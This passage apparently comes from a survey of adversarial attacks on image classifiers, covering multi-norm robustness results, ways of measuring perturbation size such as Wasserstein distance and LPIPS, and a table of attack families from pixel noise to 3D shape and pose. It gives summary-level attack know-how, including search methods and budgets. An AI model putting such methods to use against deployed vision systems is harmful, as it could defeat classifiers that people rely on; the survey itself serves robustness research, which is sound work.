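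Most results from 2026 cover only ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them according to the image. The combined model withstood all three kinds of noise on 18.23% of CIFAR-100 images and 39.65% of ImageNet-100 images, compared with 15.86% and 37.52% for the better of two earlier methods. *S2O* (2026) reports the best combined accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of limits on the noise.

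*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten classifiers from RobustBench under several norms. Their accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst norm than under ℓ∞ noise alone, and classifiers trained against ℓ∞ noise were consistently weakest against ℓ1 noise. A high rank on an ℓ∞ leaderboard therefore doesn't guarantee robustness even to other kinds of pixel noise.

### Measuring different kinds of change

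Comparing families fairly would require one measure of size that applies to all of them.

Measured by an **ℓp norm**, a small shift is a huge change, as with the image of one-pixel stripes. **Displacement** measures shifts well but can't measure a change of colour. A limit on displacement still permits scrambling and can exclude harmless changes. For example, a rotation of 7.5° moves the midpoint of a CIFAR-10 image's edge by about 2.1 pixels, more than the 1.6 that Jordan and colleagues allow in a flow field.

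The **Wasserstein distance** takes both brightness and position into account. For images x and z, it is

d(x, z) = the lowest possible Σ Πᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ

Πᵢⱼ is the brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Suppose two neighbouring pixels change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4. The optimal plan moves 0.1 by one pixel and leaves the rest in place, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. If the pixels were ten apart, the Wasserstein distance would be 1, but every ℓp norm of the change would stay the same.

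The attack in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* is much weaker than the Wasserstein distance allows, because its projection step is only approximate. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested this projection with a limit of 0.5. The results should have been exactly 0.5 from the starting point but were only 0.27 to 0.44 away, so the attack repeatedly moved images closer to the original than the limit required. With an exact projection and a limit of 0.005, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.4%, compared with 65.6% for the best-tuned version of the older attack. A classifier with proven ℓ∞ robustness kept 61% accuracy under the older attack, but given that attack's weakness, this is poor evidence that ℓ∞ robustness carries over to Wasserstein attacks.

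The Wasserstein distance is defined only for images with the same total brightness, so it cannot compare a picture with a slightly brighter copy. Wu and colleagues point out that even clipping values above 1 breaks this rule. The distance also works poorly on fine patterns. Shifting the striped image sideways by one pixel moves all its brightness by one pixel, whereas turning it uniformly grey moves only half of it that far, so the grey image still counts as closer to the original than the shifted one.

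A **learned perceptual distance** such as LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal features, which matches human ratings of similarity well. Jordan and colleagues used it to compare attacks on the network they had trained against both noise and flow fields. With noise alone, accuracy was 36.1%. Also allowing movements of up to 0.4 pixels lowered accuracy to 22.8% and reduced the average LPIPS distance by 7%, so the combined attack was both stronger and, by this measure, less visible. But the network used by LPIPS may have adversarial examples of its own, so LPIPS could understate how different the images look to people when an attack minimises it directly.

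**Human judgement** avoids that problem, but people's answers depend on the question and on how long they see the image, and asking them is too slow to guide an attack that takes thousands of steps.

### The families side by side

The numbers of parameters are for typical versions of each attack.

| Family | What changes | Numbers to choose | Usual search | Usual budget | Introduced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
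| Pixel noise | Every pixel value | 3,072 on CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 |
| Sparse changes | A few pixels | 5 per pixel | Greedy or evolutionary search | One pixel to about 15% of pixels | Papernot and colleagues, 2015 |
| Hue and saturation | All colours equally | 2 | Random search | No fixed limit | Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018 |
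| Colour map | Each colour by a smooth rule | Up to 46,875 | Projected gradient descent | Limit per colour channel, smoothness penalty | Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019 |
| Rotation and shift | Position of the whole image | 3 | Grid search | 30° and 10% of the image size | Fawzi and Frossard, 2015 |
| Flow field | Position of each pixel | 2,048 on CIFAR-10 | L-BFGS or gradient steps | Smoothness penalty or a few pixels | Xiao and colleagues, 2018 |
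| Wasserstein | Brightness moved between nearby pixels | Up to 76,800 on CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent | 0.5–10% of brightness moved by one pixel | *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, 2019 |
| Printed pattern | Part of a real object's surface | 3 per printed dot | Gradient averaged over many photographs | Limited area, printable colours | Sharif and colleagues, 2016 |
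| 3D texture | Colours across a whole object | 3 per texture dot | Gradient averaged over many views | Penalty on visible colour differences | Athalye and colleagues, 2018 |
| Lighting | Light falling on the scene | 147 | Gradient through a renderer | 0.1 per lighting coefficient | Zeng and colleagues, 2017 |
| Shape | Corner points of a 3D model | 3 per point, often over 30,000 | Gradient through a renderer | 0.002 per axis or a smoothness penalty | Liu and colleagues, 2018 |
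| Pose or viewpoint | Position and angle of the object or camera | 6 | Random search or estimated gradients | Limits on angles and distance | Alcorn and colleagues, 2018 |
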